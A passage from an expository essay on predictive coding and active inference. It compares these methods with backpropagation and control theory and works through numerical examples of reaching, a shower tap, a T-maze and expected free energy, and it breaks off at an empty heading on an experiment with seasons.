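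The exact match with backpropagation depends on modifying the predictive coding algorithm. Rosenbaum (2022) explains in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* that the unmodified algorithm doesn't generally arrive at backpropagation's gradients. The modified algorithm does, because the network holds its predictions at the values they had before it received the correct answer, which researchers call the fixed prediction assumption. Rosenbaum proved that with a step size of 1, the modified algorithm computes the exact gradients in as many steps as the network has layers. Because it does this by performing backpropagation "with extra steps", he questions whether it is any more biologically plausible. In his test on a six-layer image network, the unmodified algorithm failed to converge, while the modified one took 848 seconds at a small step size and 300 at a step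 size of 1, compared with 58 for backpropagation.

The fixed prediction assumption weakens the match with backpropagation as evidence that perception and learning share a mechanism. Under this assumption, the revised estimates of the hidden states do not affect the predictions. The network matches backpropagation because most of the results of perception go unused.

### Learning from the settled state

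Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, instead treat the departure from backpropagation as an advantage. They argue that earlier researchers matched backpropagation only by limiting how much the correct answer could change the network's activity. Without such limits, the network first finds the activity it should have had, then changes its connections to make that activity more likely next time. They call this prospective configuration. In the chain above, the hidden unit settles at 1.5, and a change of 0.5 in the first connection would let the input alone produce 1.5.

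In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Backpropagation weakens the path from the sight to the sound. Part of that path also leads to the smell, so the bear will now expect a weaker smell of salmon, although its original prediction of the smell was correct. In a predictive coding network, the shared hidden activity falls before the connections change. The lower activity predicts too little smell, and this error strengthens the connection to the smell, which preserves the correct prediction.

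Song and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation on tasks like those an animal faces, where it must learn from one experience at a time, from few examples or in a changing environment. They chose the best learning rate for each method. Predictive coding did better throughout, and in a 15-layer network its test error on images fell faster. Most of these conditions are hard for backpropagation, which usually averages over a batch of examples before each update, so the results don't show which method is better for ordinary machine learning. But they are the strongest evidence that inference can improve learning.

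### Training deeper networks

Depth has been the main practical obstacle. The error starts at the output and moves back one layer per settling step, and each step multiplies it by the step size. With a step size of 0.1, a layer ten steps from the output first receives about one ten-billionth of the error. If the settling stops early, the layers near the input hardly learn.

Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the networks so that activity stays stable as layers are added, and trained them with up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. Mohammadi and Ororbia object that these networks have shortcuts which carry a copy of the input almost to the output, so the networks can be accurate while their middle layers barely change. They removed the shortcuts and sent the output error directly back to selected hidden layers. Their networks also reached 128 layers, but again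 on easy tasks, MNIST and a similar set of clothing images.

Another method, in *ePC* (2025), adjusts the errors directly and derives the activities from them. It reaches the same settled state without the fading signal. But every settling step uses backpropagation, as *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) describes, so the method gives up the local computation that made predictive coding attractive as a model of the brain. *ePC* presents it as a tool for simulation. A simpler way to speed up training is to choose better starting values for the activities. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) reports that this makes training up to five times faster, measured by the number of matrix multiplications that must run in sequence.

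The largest test so far used ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used as a benchmark for image recognition. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on the full-size images. Its five best guesses did not include the correct label in 13.23 per cent of test cases, compared with 12.2 per cent for the same network trained with backpropagation. The researchers believe nobody had trained a predictive coding network at this scale before.

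Kerjan and colleagues' method nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, then slightly away from it, and compares the two settled states. As the nudge shrinks, the updates approach those of backpropagation. On a reduced version of ImageNet, nudging clearly beat the more usual method of setting the output's value directly, though the two had done about equally well on an easier dataset. The best result at scale thus comes from a network that stays close to backpropagation, so it doesn't support the idea that large departures from backpropagation help on big tasks. Kerjan and colleagues concede that comparing two states is harder to justify as neuroscience.

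### Prediction errors in the cortex

These networks show that the updates can work, but whether brains use them depends on whether the cortex contains neurons that signal errors. Whittington and Bogacz point to recordings from perceptual decision tasks in which the activity resembled the model's errors. Millidge and colleagues cite repetition suppression, the weaker response to a repeated stimulus. Predictive coding explains it as an error that shrinks once the brain expects the stimulus.

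A neuron that simply tires would also respond less to a repeated stimulus. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by teaching an animal to expect a change and then repeating the old stimulus instead. An error neuron, unlike a tired one, should respond strongly to the unexpected repeat.

Even a clear response to surprise would be difficult to interpret. Rosenbaum fed photographs of a triceratops and an Irish wolfhound to a 19-layer network already trained on ImageNet and mapped the size of the prediction errors at two of its layers. Large errors did not necessarily correspond to surprising features of the picture. Under the fixed prediction assumption, an error measures how much a unit's activity affects the final loss, and this effect can be large even for an ordinary patch of fur. If recorded neurons did not respond to surprise, that would therefore be evidence against the simplest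 form of predictive coding, but not against every network that learns by these rules.

Recordings count against the version with fixed predictions. The microcircuit paper notes that signals involved in learning strongly influence neural activity in living animals, whereas the fixed prediction assumption requires that they leave it almost unchanged. For example, Song and colleagues describe how, when an animal has to predict a delivery of juice, the juice's arrival quickly changes activity in several regions of the cortex, including the one for taste. We would expect this if activity settles before the connections change. It is weaker evidence for separate error neurons, since juice would excite many neurons under any theory.

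Song and colleagues also report that prospective configuration reproduces results from human and rat experiments on movement, fear and reward that backpropagation does not. When matching experimental data, they tuned each method's learning rate to fit, so the comparison is fair to backpropagation, but it tests only two methods. The comparison also concerns the order in which activity and connections change, and a brain could follow that order without a separate population of error neurons.

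## Movement as making a prediction come true

According to active inference, movement makes sensations fit the brain's predictions. When a woman reaches for her kitchen door handle, her brain predicts how an arm moving towards the handle would feel. Her arm is still at her side, so the prediction is wrong, and her reflexes remove the error by moving the arm. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) explains grasping a cup in the same way and notes that researchers still debate this account.

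### From prediction to muscle

The relevant sensations are proprioceptive, meaning they come from the muscles, tendons and joints and carry information about the body's position. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, explain the mechanism with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle. Sensors in the muscle signal the stretch to the spinal cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract until the sensors return to their earlier state. Adams and colleagues propose that voluntary movement uses the same circuit, but that the motor cortex starts it by changing the prediction, and the muscle contracts until the sensation matches.

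In most theories of motor control, the cortex sends commands. An inverse model computes which contractions would produce the desired result, and a forward model uses a copy of the command to predict how the movement will feel. Adams and colleagues argue that the cortex needs only the forward model, because reflexes turn its predictions into contractions. In optimal control theory, the best commands are those that minimise a cost function. Adams and colleagues repeat Friston's 2011 argument for replacing that function with a prior belief about the path the limb will take.

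Predictions and commands would travel down the same nerve fibres, so it isn't obvious how to tell them apart. Adams and colleagues argue that a command to a muscle should have the same effect whatever the limb is doing, whereas a prediction specifies a result, and the contraction needed to achieve it depends on where the limb starts. They cite experiments in which electrically stimulating a monkey's motor cortex activated the biceps or the triceps depending on how far the arm was bent. Half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place from any starting position. Critics object that such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal output.

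Even if the cortex specifies results, it need not predict them. In threshold control theory, an older rival, the cortex sets the muscle length at which the stretch reflex begins to act, and this threshold isn't a prediction. The monkey experiments seem to fit either theory. Adams and colleagues therefore also compare the wiring of the motor system with that of the visual system, where they take descending connections to carry predictions. The descending motor connections resemble the visual ones in most respects. For example, both spread widely and modulate their targets rather than drive them. This resemblance supports their account only if the descending visual connections do carry predictions.

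### A reach in one dimension

The rule for action in continuous time is

da/dt = −(∂s/∂a)ᵀ Π ε

Here a is the action, for example the strength of the signal to each muscle, and da/dt is its rate of change. The prediction error ε is the sensation s minus the predicted sensation, and Π is the precision of that error. The derivative ∂s/∂a is how much the sensation changes when the action changes slightly. With several muscles and sensors, it is a table of such numbers, and the transpose, marked ᵀ, combines the errors from all the sensors that each muscle affects. The minus sign means that the action changes in the direction that reduces the error.

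Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, derive the rule from the chain rule of calculus. Action doesn't appear in the free energy F and can change it only by changing the sensation, so the slope of F with respect to action is the slope with respect to sensation, Πε, multiplied by ∂s/∂a.

Suppose a hand moves along a line. It starts at 0, its sensors report its position exactly, and the brain has a prior expectation that it is at 10. Both precisions are 1. If μ is the brain's belief about the position, then apart from constants

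F = ½(s − μ)² + ½(μ − 10)²

While the hand stays at 0, the belief settles at 5, where the two errors balance. F is then 25, compared with 50 if the belief equaled either the sensed position or the expected one. The belief is false, because the hand hasn't moved, but it starts the movement. The sensed position is 5 below the predicted one, so ε is −5. If one unit of action moves the hand by one unit, ∂s/∂a is 1 and the action grows at a rate of 5.

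| Hand position s | Belief μ | Error s − μ | Rate of change of action | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that the belief settles much faster than the hand moves. Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that behaves similarly. It sensed a temperature of 20 and expected 4. While it couldn't move, its belief lay between the two. Once it could move, it did so until the sensed temperature, its belief and its expectation were all 4.

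In the reach, perception and movement reduce the same F, so they pass the test of quantity. But learning can also reduce F. The rule that lowered the animal's expected food size would also lower the woman's expected hand position, because her belief of 5 is below the expected 10. If the expectation changed as fast as the hand, they would meet at 5. F and every error would then be zero, but her hand would have stopped halfway to the door.

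The equation for F allows the motor system to correct its proprioceptive predictions instead of fulfilling them. Adams and colleagues say it should fulfil them, which adds an assumption about which quantities may change, and how fast.

### Where the effect of action comes from

The rule can't work without ∂s/∂a. If the brain had the sign wrong and used −1 in the reach, the action would fall instead of rising. The hand would move from 0 to negative positions, the error would grow, and the hand would accelerate away from the target.

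Perception does not have this difficulty, because the animal judging its food could calculate from its own model how the predicted light would change with its estimate. But the effect of a muscle signal on a sensation depends on the arm, its load and everything else between the signal and the sensor.

Buckley and colleagues call ∂s/∂a an inverse model and assume that it is hard-wired. They admit that this looks troublesome at first, but argue that actions need to fulfil only proprioceptive predictions, and that a muscle has a simple relation to its own sensors. Contracting a muscle shortens it, whether the person is opening a door or playing the piano. The right sign could therefore have evolved as part of the reflex, without needing to be learned. Adams and colleagues likewise limit the reflex to the last and easiest step, from a predicted muscle sensation to a contraction.

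This is a plausible answer for muscles, but it doesn't cover Buckley and colleagues' simulation. Their agent lives on a line with a heat source at the centre, so the temperature falls in both directions. To cool down, it must move right when it is to the right of the source and left when it is to the left, so a reflex with a fixed sign would fail on one side. The agent's model represents temperature and its rate of change but not position, so it can't tell which side it is on. The simulation supplies the correct ∂s/∂a from the equation for the true temperature. Buckley and colleagues do note that their implementation treats all kinds of sensory input alike, and that most existing models require the modeller to provide an explicit model of the world.

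Reflexes therefore bridge Demski's gradient gap, the lack of feedback on how to improve an action, because they have the direction of correction built in. They correct only towards the predicted sensation, however. A beginner on the violin has working reflexes, so she can put her fingers wherever she expects them to be, but she still doesn't know which finger position will give a good note and can't learn this from her reflexes.

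She could learn this by playing many notes, attending to how each one feels and sounds, and using her prediction errors to improve a forward model that links the two. Adams and colleagues think that people learn most of their motor priors during development and are born with only some, such as innate reflexes. They don't examine in detail where the descending predictions come from. Most of the difficulty of learning to act now lies in forming these predictions, since a brain that could predict the sensations of playing well would already have solved the hard part.

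### Sensory attenuation

*The Anatomy of Inference* (2018) explains that the brain can use a proprioceptive error either to update its expectations or to drive a movement. If the woman's brain fully trusted the signals from the arm at her side, it would give up the prediction that the arm was moving, and the arm would stay where it was.

Proponents of active inference therefore suggest that when a movement is about to begin, the brain gives less weight to evidence about the body's present state, which they call sensory attenuation. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (2025) describes a closely related process, in which the brain sets a desired sensation and suppresses updates to it, leaving the reflexes to produce it.

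In the one-dimensional reach, sensory precision both determines how strongly the sensed position pulls on the belief and multiplies the error that drives the hand. The table below gives the belief and the rate of change of the action while the hand is still at 0, with the precision of the prior expectation fixed at 1.

| Precision of sensed position | Belief μ | Rate if the reflex uses the same precision | Rate if the reflex keeps a precision of 1 |
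| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

If a single precision governs both the belief and the reflex, attenuation makes the error larger but the movement slower. Attenuation helps only if the brain discounts the sensation when forming its belief while the reflex still responds to the error at full strength. The circuit Adams and colleagues propose might allow this, because it has separate signals for adjusting the gain of the reflex. But if the same error has different weights in the belief update and the movement, the two no longer descend exactly the same F. More elaborate models, with separate sensory channels or hidden states that change over time, may avoid this problem.

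Attenuation also reduces accuracy. In the bottom row, the brain believes the hand is at 9 when it is at 0. This is the correct posterior for a model that places the hand at 10 and gives little weight to the sensors, but the model is wrong about where the hand is now.

Buckley and colleagues found that their agent's behaviour was extremely sensitive to its precisions. In theory, minimising free energy should also set the precisions, but they consider it far from clear how this would work in an agent behaving in complex ways.

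### Thermostats and forecasts

When the expectation stays at 10, the hand behaves much like a room with a thermostat. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes uses a thermostat to argue that active inference makes simple systems harder to understand. A metal coil moves as the temperature changes and switches on a heater when it passes a set point. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true.

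Byrnes asks what happens if a thermostat's coil is sticky, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour. He also asks about two thermostats sharing a heater that turns on only when both call for heat, or when either does. He expects people who think of the thermostat as a feedback controller to answer easily and people who think of it as making predictions to struggle. He once designed a complicated control system with several interacting loops, and is sure that active inference wouldn't have helped.

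Byrnes also objects to how the word "prediction" is used. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, by producing a signal now that someone has optimised to approximate a later signal. A thermostat predicts only implicitly, in that the room ends up at the set point. He thinks using one word for both hides what is special about the cortex, which can build complex predictive models and consult them when it plans.

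By his definition, the expectation of 10 in the reach isn't an explicit prediction, because nothing adjusted it to match the hand's future position. The reflex adjusted the hand instead. If the brain fixed its belief at 10, the rule would become da/dt = 10 − s, which is a feedback controller with a set point of 10. Letting the belief settle halfway only halves the speed. Describing such a simple case as inference adds nothing useful.

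Active inference may add more to the explanation of a real reach. The woman's sensors are noisy, and her brain has to know how a successful reach feels in dozens of muscles. That knowledge is an explicit prediction that experience can correct. The expectation that she is now reaching is closer to a set point. Active inference puts both into one generative model, but Byrnes's distinction between them still applies within that model.

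In *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024) trace part of the theory to the control theory of the cyberneticists, who explained goal-directed action as reducing the difference between a desired state and a sensed one. The paper also describes extending the reflex account to the body's internal regulation. The brain would predict a temperature, for example, and autonomic reflexes would bring it about.

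*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) answers that control theory works well for systems that engineers designed but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and trained neural networks. This is a reasonable defence of looking for a more general theory, though it doesn't make the thermostat any easier to understand. The reply also objects that Byrnes never defines explicit and implicit prediction, but he does briefly define the explicit kind. In response to the claim that perception and action need different algorithms, the reply agrees that builders almost always implement them separately but maintains that a modeller should also study how the two behave together.

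The reply makes a larger concession about the theory's foundations. It describes the step from the free-energy principle to an agent with beliefs about its future as unconvincing, and suggests treating active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it.

The reply cites, as possible evidence for the step, a 2022 experiment in which Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong and observed apparent learning within five minutes. Neurons in a dish have no reflex arc for moving a paddle. If the cultures did learn to play, they must have learned how their activity affected the game, and the continuous-time rule for action takes that effect as given.

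### Designing the estimator and the controller apart

Control engineers have their own account of how perception and action fit together. For one important class of problems, they can design the two separately and lose nothing. An estimator works out the state of the system from noisy measurements, and a controller then acts on the best estimate as if it were certain. The separation principle states the conditions under which this combination is optimal. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory and active inference*, list five:

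- The system and its measurements follow linear equations.
- The noise is Gaussian.
- The designer knows how large the noise is.
- The cost is quadratic, for instance the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort.
- The estimator knows every force on the system, including the controller's own commands.

Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG. Its equations show why the estimator and the controller can be designed separately. The settings of both depend on how the system moves, but only the estimator's depend on the noise and only the controller's depend on the cost. An engineer could therefore replace a blurred sensor with a sharp one without changing the controller.

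Baltieri and Buckley see this principle as a precise version of the idea that perception and action are separate modules of the mind. Adding feedback from the world doesn't remove the separation, since an LQG system also has feedback. They accept that animals might approximately meet the first four conditions, but doubt that the fifth has a sensible approximate form. Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain's motor signals give its sensory areas an accurate enough copy of each command.

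Baltieri and Buckley (2019) tested the fifth condition in a simulation in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*. The task was to bring a one-kilogram block on a frictionless surface to rest at a target. LQG controllers did this from five random starting points. When an external force that their model did not include began to push the block, they slowed it but did not stop it from moving away from the target, and their estimates of its motion became inaccurate.

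The active inference controller had no copy of its own commands, and its model of the world was deliberately false. The model included an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it down. The controller's actions made the block move roughly as if both existed, and they compensated for the unknown force. Baltieri and Buckley show that in linear models this method is equivalent to integral control, a standard technique that adds up the error over time and keeps changing the push until the error is gone.

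The hand on the line works the same way. If a weight holds it 3 units back, so that s = a − 3, the action grows until it reaches 13 and the hand is at 10. The brain needs no information about the weight. But engineers can also add integral action to an ordinary controller, and the LQG controllers in the simulation lacked it. The result is therefore good evidence that a controller shouldn't depend on knowing every force, but weaker evidence against building perception and action as separate parts.

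### When an action also teaches

The separation principle also fails when an action changes what the agent can learn. In an LQG problem, actions can't do this because the equation for the uncertainty of the state estimate doesn't include them. The controller therefore never has a reason to try something merely to find out what happens.

Suppose a guest is using an unfamiliar shower, and the water is 10 degrees too cold. Turning the tap left by u units changes the temperature by u degrees, but she thinks it is equally likely to warm the water or cool it. Her penalty each minute is the square of the remaining error, so the expected penalty after a turn of u is ½(10 − u)² + ½(10 + u)², or 100 + u². If she considers only that minute, her best choice is to leave the tap where it is. But a minute later the water is still too cold and she has learned nothing about the tap, so her total penalty over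 two minutes is 200.

If she turns the tap by one unit, the expected penalty for the first minute rises to 101. But she then knows which way the tap works and can remove the error completely in the second minute, so the total is also 101. Engineers call this dual control because the action both controls the system and provides information about it. A controller that treats its best estimate as certain misses this benefit. The guest's average estimate is that the tap has no effect, so such a controller would see no reason to turn it.

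The rule for action in continuous time has the same weakness. If the guest uses her average estimate in it, ∂s/∂a is zero, so da/dt is zero and she stays under the cold water indefinitely. The rule responds only to the present error and doesn't account for what she would learn by acting. To turn the tap, she has to compare courses of action by their likely consequences, including what she would learn from each.

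## Planning with expected free energy

Active inference has a second kind of agent for comparisons like the guest's. It works in discrete steps, keeps its knowledge in tables of probabilities, and scores whole courses of action before taking any of them. *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard version and tests it on a simulated rat.

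### The rat and its tables

The rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. Food lies in the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The rat can make only two moves, and it can't leave the left or right arm after entering it.

The rat's generative model has eight hidden states, one for each combination of four places and two positions of the food. An observation table gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. A transition table for each action gives the probability of each next state. The preference prior, C(o), gives higher probability to the observations the rat wants. A policy here is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "lower arm, then left arm", and the rat considers ten of them.

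After each observation, the rat goes through the same cycle. It infers the hidden states by minimising variational free energy F, separately for each policy, because where it will be depends on what it does. It then scores each policy by its expected free energy G and gives the policy a probability proportional to exp(−F − γG), so a lower G makes a policy more likely. The precision γ sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. The rat averages its forecasts of the next observation over all the policies, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action that comes closest to producing that average. This choice of action is a discrete version of the reflex that moved the hand.

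After each trial the rat updates its tables by counting. In this simulation it already knew the observation and transition tables and had to learn only how often the food was on each side. It began with a count of 8 for each side. A trial with food on the left adds 1 to the left count, which raises the probability of left from 8/16 to 9/17. The food changed sides in the first couple of trials and then stayed where it was. For 20 trials the rat visited the cue before it fetched the food. After that it was confident enough to go straight to the food, so it spent two steps with the food instead of one.

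### The two forms of G

For a single step, the definition is

G(π) = −E_{Q(o|π)} KL[Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π)] − E_{Q(o|π)} ln C(o)

Q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe under policy π. The divergence measures how far an observation would move the agent's belief about the hidden state, and its average over the forecast is the expected information gain. The other term is the expected log preference. G is therefore low when the agent expects a policy to yield a lot of information and lead to observations it prefers. Both terms are in nats, so the agent can trade one against the other. For a policy with several steps, the agent sums G over the steps.

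Information gain also equals the entropy of the forecast observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Putting this into the definition gives

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + E_{Q(s|π)} H[P(o|s)]

The first term, risk, measures how far the forecast observations are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even to somebody who knew the hidden state. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues give a noisy discotheque as an example of an ambiguous place.

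### The maze in numbers

A simplified maze shows how the terms work. Suppose the food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, the other arm gives a shock, and the cue always points to the food. The rat's preferences are proportional to exp(2) for food, exp(0) for nothing and exp(−2) for a shock. Dividing by their sum, 8.52, and taking logs gives log preferences of −0.14 for food, −2.14 for nothing and −4.14 for a shock. The rat has no preference about which way the cue points.

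Suppose the rat has one move. If it enters an arm at random, it gets food or a shock with equal odds, so its expected log preference is −2.14. Either result would tell it where the food is, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so G is 2.14 − 0.69, or 1.45. If it goes to the cue, it is certain to get neither food nor a shock, which also has a log preference of −2.14, and it again learns where the food is, so G is also 1.45. Staying at the centre has a G of 2.14. The rat is therefore indifferent between going to the cue and entering an arm at random, and prefers either to staying put.

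The second form of G gives the same answers. For both the cue and the blind choice, the risk is 1.45 and the ambiguity is zero. If the cue were a light that flickered at random, its risk would still be 1.45, but its ambiguity would be 0.69, so visiting it would be no better than staying put.

With two moves, the result depends on whether the rat can plan to act on what it sees. If it sees the cue first and its second move may depend on it, the rat can count on food at the second step, which adds only 0.14 to G, for a total of 1.59. If it enters an arm at random, it has to stay there. It then learns nothing new at the second step, and the expected log preference is the same as at the first, so the second step adds 2.14 to the first step's 1.45, for a total of 3.59.

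| Plan | G as a fixed sequence | G if the second move may depend on the first observation | Minus expected log preference, with the same freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue, then an arm | 2.90 | 1.59 | 2.29 |
| An arm at random, then stay | 2.90 | 3.59 | 4.29 |
| Cue, then stay at the cue | 2.90 | 3.59 | 4.29 |
| Wait at the centre, then an arm | 3.59 | 3.59 | 4.29 |

The column for fixed sequences shows how the standard scheme would score plans in this maze. It has to evaluate "cue, then left" as a fixed sequence, and its forecast for the second step leaves out what the cue will have shown. The forecast for an arm therefore still gives even odds of food and shock. The scheme also counts the same 0.69 nats twice, once for each step at an informative place, so three quite different plans tie.

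In the original simulation, the arms were slightly unreliable. The correct one gave food 98 per cent of the time, so visiting an arm would teach the rat about 0.10 nats less than seeing the cue would. This difference was enough to rank "cue, then an arm" above "an arm, then stay". Once the rat had seen the cue, it updated its beliefs, scored the policies again and went to the correct arm. The scheme behaved sensibly, although its initial forecasts didn't include why the cue is useful.

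### What information is worth

The last column of the table leaves out the curiosity term and uses only the expected log preference. "Cue, then an arm" still wins by 2 nats, the same margin as in the column before it. The margin is the same because every plan in the table ends with the rat knowing where the food is, so the curiosity term gives each plan the same bonus of 0.69. "Cue, then an arm" wins because the rat can use the cue to get food.

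Expected log preference also tells the rat when to stop visiting the cue. Going straight to an arm is better once the probability of food there exceeds 0.75, since a correct guess earns two steps with food. (The simulated rat gave up the cue when its counts stood at about 27 to 9, which is 0.75, though its own scoring was different and the match may be a coincidence.)

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the theorem behind this result. If a Bayesian agent can get free evidence before it decides, looking at the evidence never lowers its expected utility, and raises it if some possible result would change its choice. After each possible result, the agent can still take the action it would have chosen without looking, or switch to one that now seems better. Its expected utility after each result is therefore at least as high as if it had kept its original choice, and the same holds for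 the average over all results. The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent will update by Bayes' rule, and that looking doesn't alter what it is looking at.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, credits the same idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory, which defines the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem with hidden states, such as the maze.) If the rat saw the cue before making any move, its expected log preference would rise from −2.14 to −0.14, so the cue is worth 2 nats to the rat.

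Information gain can be positive even when the value of information is zero. Suppose the cue shows how a coin landed in another room, which has no bearing on the food. The rat would gain ln 2 nats by looking, so G still includes a credit of 0.69 for the visit. But the information has no value, because neither result would change what the rat does next.

With the preferences above, this curiosity does little harm. A rat that knew the food was on the left would go there, because food scores 2 nats more than nothing and looking at the coin scores only 0.69 more. But if its preferences were a quarter as strong, proportional to exp(0.5), exp(0) and exp(−0.5), going left and staying there would score 1.0 nats more than two steps of nothing, while looking at the coin first and then going left would score 0.69 + 0.5, or 1.19 more. The rat would give up one of its two steps with food to look at the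 coin. If somebody tossed the coin again at every step, the rat would keep looking at it and never go to the food.

Wei shows that this is a general property of G. In an ordinary POMDP, the best achievable value is a convex function of the agent's belief, so an agent that is more certain of the hidden state generally expects to do better. An information bonus works against this, because an agent that is already certain has no information left to gain. Wei concludes that the agent may become "distracted" from its task. The remedy is to scale up the preferences. If the modeller multiplies every reward by λ before turning it into a log preference, the agent in effect maximises reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. Whoever sets the preferences therefore also decides how curious the agent will be, even if everybody agrees on what it should want.

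### G as an approximation to Bayes-optimal planning

Wei takes G as given and asks how much worse an agent that minimises it does than one that plans perfectly. He compares three planners that all observe the world and update their beliefs as they go, and differ only in how they look ahead. The Bayes-optimal planner takes into account that later actions can depend on later observations. The open-loop planner chooses as if it would never observe anything again. The standard active inference agent also makes open-loop forecasts, but adds the expected information gain to its reward.

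In the maze, an open-loop planner without the bonus would see no difference between any of the plans, since each has an expected log preference of −4.29. The bonus gives it a reason to leave the centre, and Wei's main result generalises this. The gap between each planner and the Bayes-optimal one is at most

open-loop: ε/(1−d) + (K+1)dRI/(1−d)²

active inference: ε/(1−d) + (K+1)dRI/(1−d)² − (K+1)I/(1−d)

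Here d is the discount factor, by which the agents multiply rewards for each step of delay, and R is the largest possible size of a reward. I is the average information that the Bayes-optimal planner gains per step. K is an upper limit on how much more often the other two planners reach any given situation than the optimal one does, and ε measures how far their preferred actions differ from the optimal planner's. The extra term in the second line is the improvement from curiosity.

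Wei concludes from this that G approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. The result is weaker than it sounds, because both lines are upper limits on how badly an agent can do, and an agent with a smaller limit doesn't necessarily do better. The improvement can also be small. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the log preferences from the maze, where R is 4.14, the extra term removes less than 3 per cent of the term before it. Wei also assumes that the active inference agent's actions are at least as close to optimal as the open-loop planner's, and that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, though the maze holds only 0.69 nats in total. He considers his assumptions conservative and notes that in many problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the three planners hardly differ.

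### When active inference maximises reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves a more exact result under stricter conditions. The agent must know the transition probabilities and the rewards, and its inference about hidden states must be exact. Its preferences must also be so strong that, in the limit, C gives probability only to the highest-reward states. Under these conditions, the action sequence with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie on expected reward, G is lowest for those that keep the agent's options open while making its observations informative.

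The best fixed sequence can still be much worse than the best plan. The standard method for finding the best plan is backward induction, which starts from the last decision. In the maze, the planner would first work out the best second move for each thing it might have seen. If it has seen a cue, the best second move is to follow it. The planner would then choose the first move based on what each option would allow it to do next. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard active inference scheme matches backward induction when the agent plans one step ahead "but not beyond". The scheme takes into account future courses of action that the agent would reject when it reached them.

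Sophisticated inference, which Friston and others introduced in 2021, corrects this by defining G recursively. The G of an action is its G for the next step, plus the average G of the best action that could follow each possible observation. This method produced the 1.59 in the table. Da Costa and colleagues prove that with exact inference and the same extreme preferences, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. However, the search tree grows quickly because it branches at every action and every observation. An agent with five possible moves that plans nine steps ahead has almost two million action sequences before counting observations. Working versions therefore cut off branches that look unlikely or unpromising, and can miss rewards that lie further along them.

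Wei calculates that the weight on information gain falls to zero as preferences become extreme. The agent that provably maximises reward therefore uses information gain only to choose between plans with equal expected reward. It still visits the cue, for the reason Good's theorem gives. At ordinary strengths of preference, sophisticated inference plans as well as a Bayes-optimal agent would, but it maximises reward plus a bonus for information rather than reward alone.

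Da Costa and colleagues question whether reward is the right standard for judging behaviour. They cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open even when told to maximise reward. They add that this doesn't show people have a goal other than reward, because exploring generally brings more reward in the long run.

### Planning in order to learn

So far the rat has known its observation and transition tables and been uncertain only about the present state. An agent that has to learn the tables can gain information about their parameters as well as about the state. For example, it can find out which side the food is on today, which is a state, and how reliable the cue is in general, which is a parameter it can use in every later trial.

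Active inference includes this by adding a term to G called novelty, the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs about the parameters before and after an observation. Suppose a new arm gives food with an unknown probability, and the agent starts with a count of 1 for food and 1 for no food, which makes every probability equally likely. The first visit has a novelty of 0.19 nats. Once the counts reach 10 and 10, another visit has a novelty of only 0.02. With this term, the agent favors places it hasn't tried much, but the effect weakens as the counts grow.

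Bayes-adaptive planning reaches a similar result without any bonus. It treats the agent's beliefs about the tables as part of the state. The agent doesn't know the probability of food, but it knows how its counts would change after each possible result. This turns a problem with unknown tables into a larger problem with known tables, which backward induction can solve.

For example, suppose a familiar arm gives food with probability 0.52, the new arm has counts of 1 and 1, and the agent has two visits. Going to the familiar arm twice yields 1.04 meals on average. A first visit to the new arm yields 0.5 meals on average. If it succeeds, the counts become 2 and 1, and the agent can return to the new arm with a 0.67 chance of food. If it fails, the agent can go back to the familiar arm. Trying the new arm first therefore yields an average of 0.5 + ½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0.52, or about 1.09 meals. The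 agent should do so purely to get more food, and the guest in the shower should turn the tap for the same reason.

In principle this is the best an agent can do, given its prior. But there are infinitely many possible combinations of counts, and in practice the agent can search only a few steps ahead. The search leaves out any benefits of learning that come later. A bonus for novelty could make up for this.

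### An experiment with seasons

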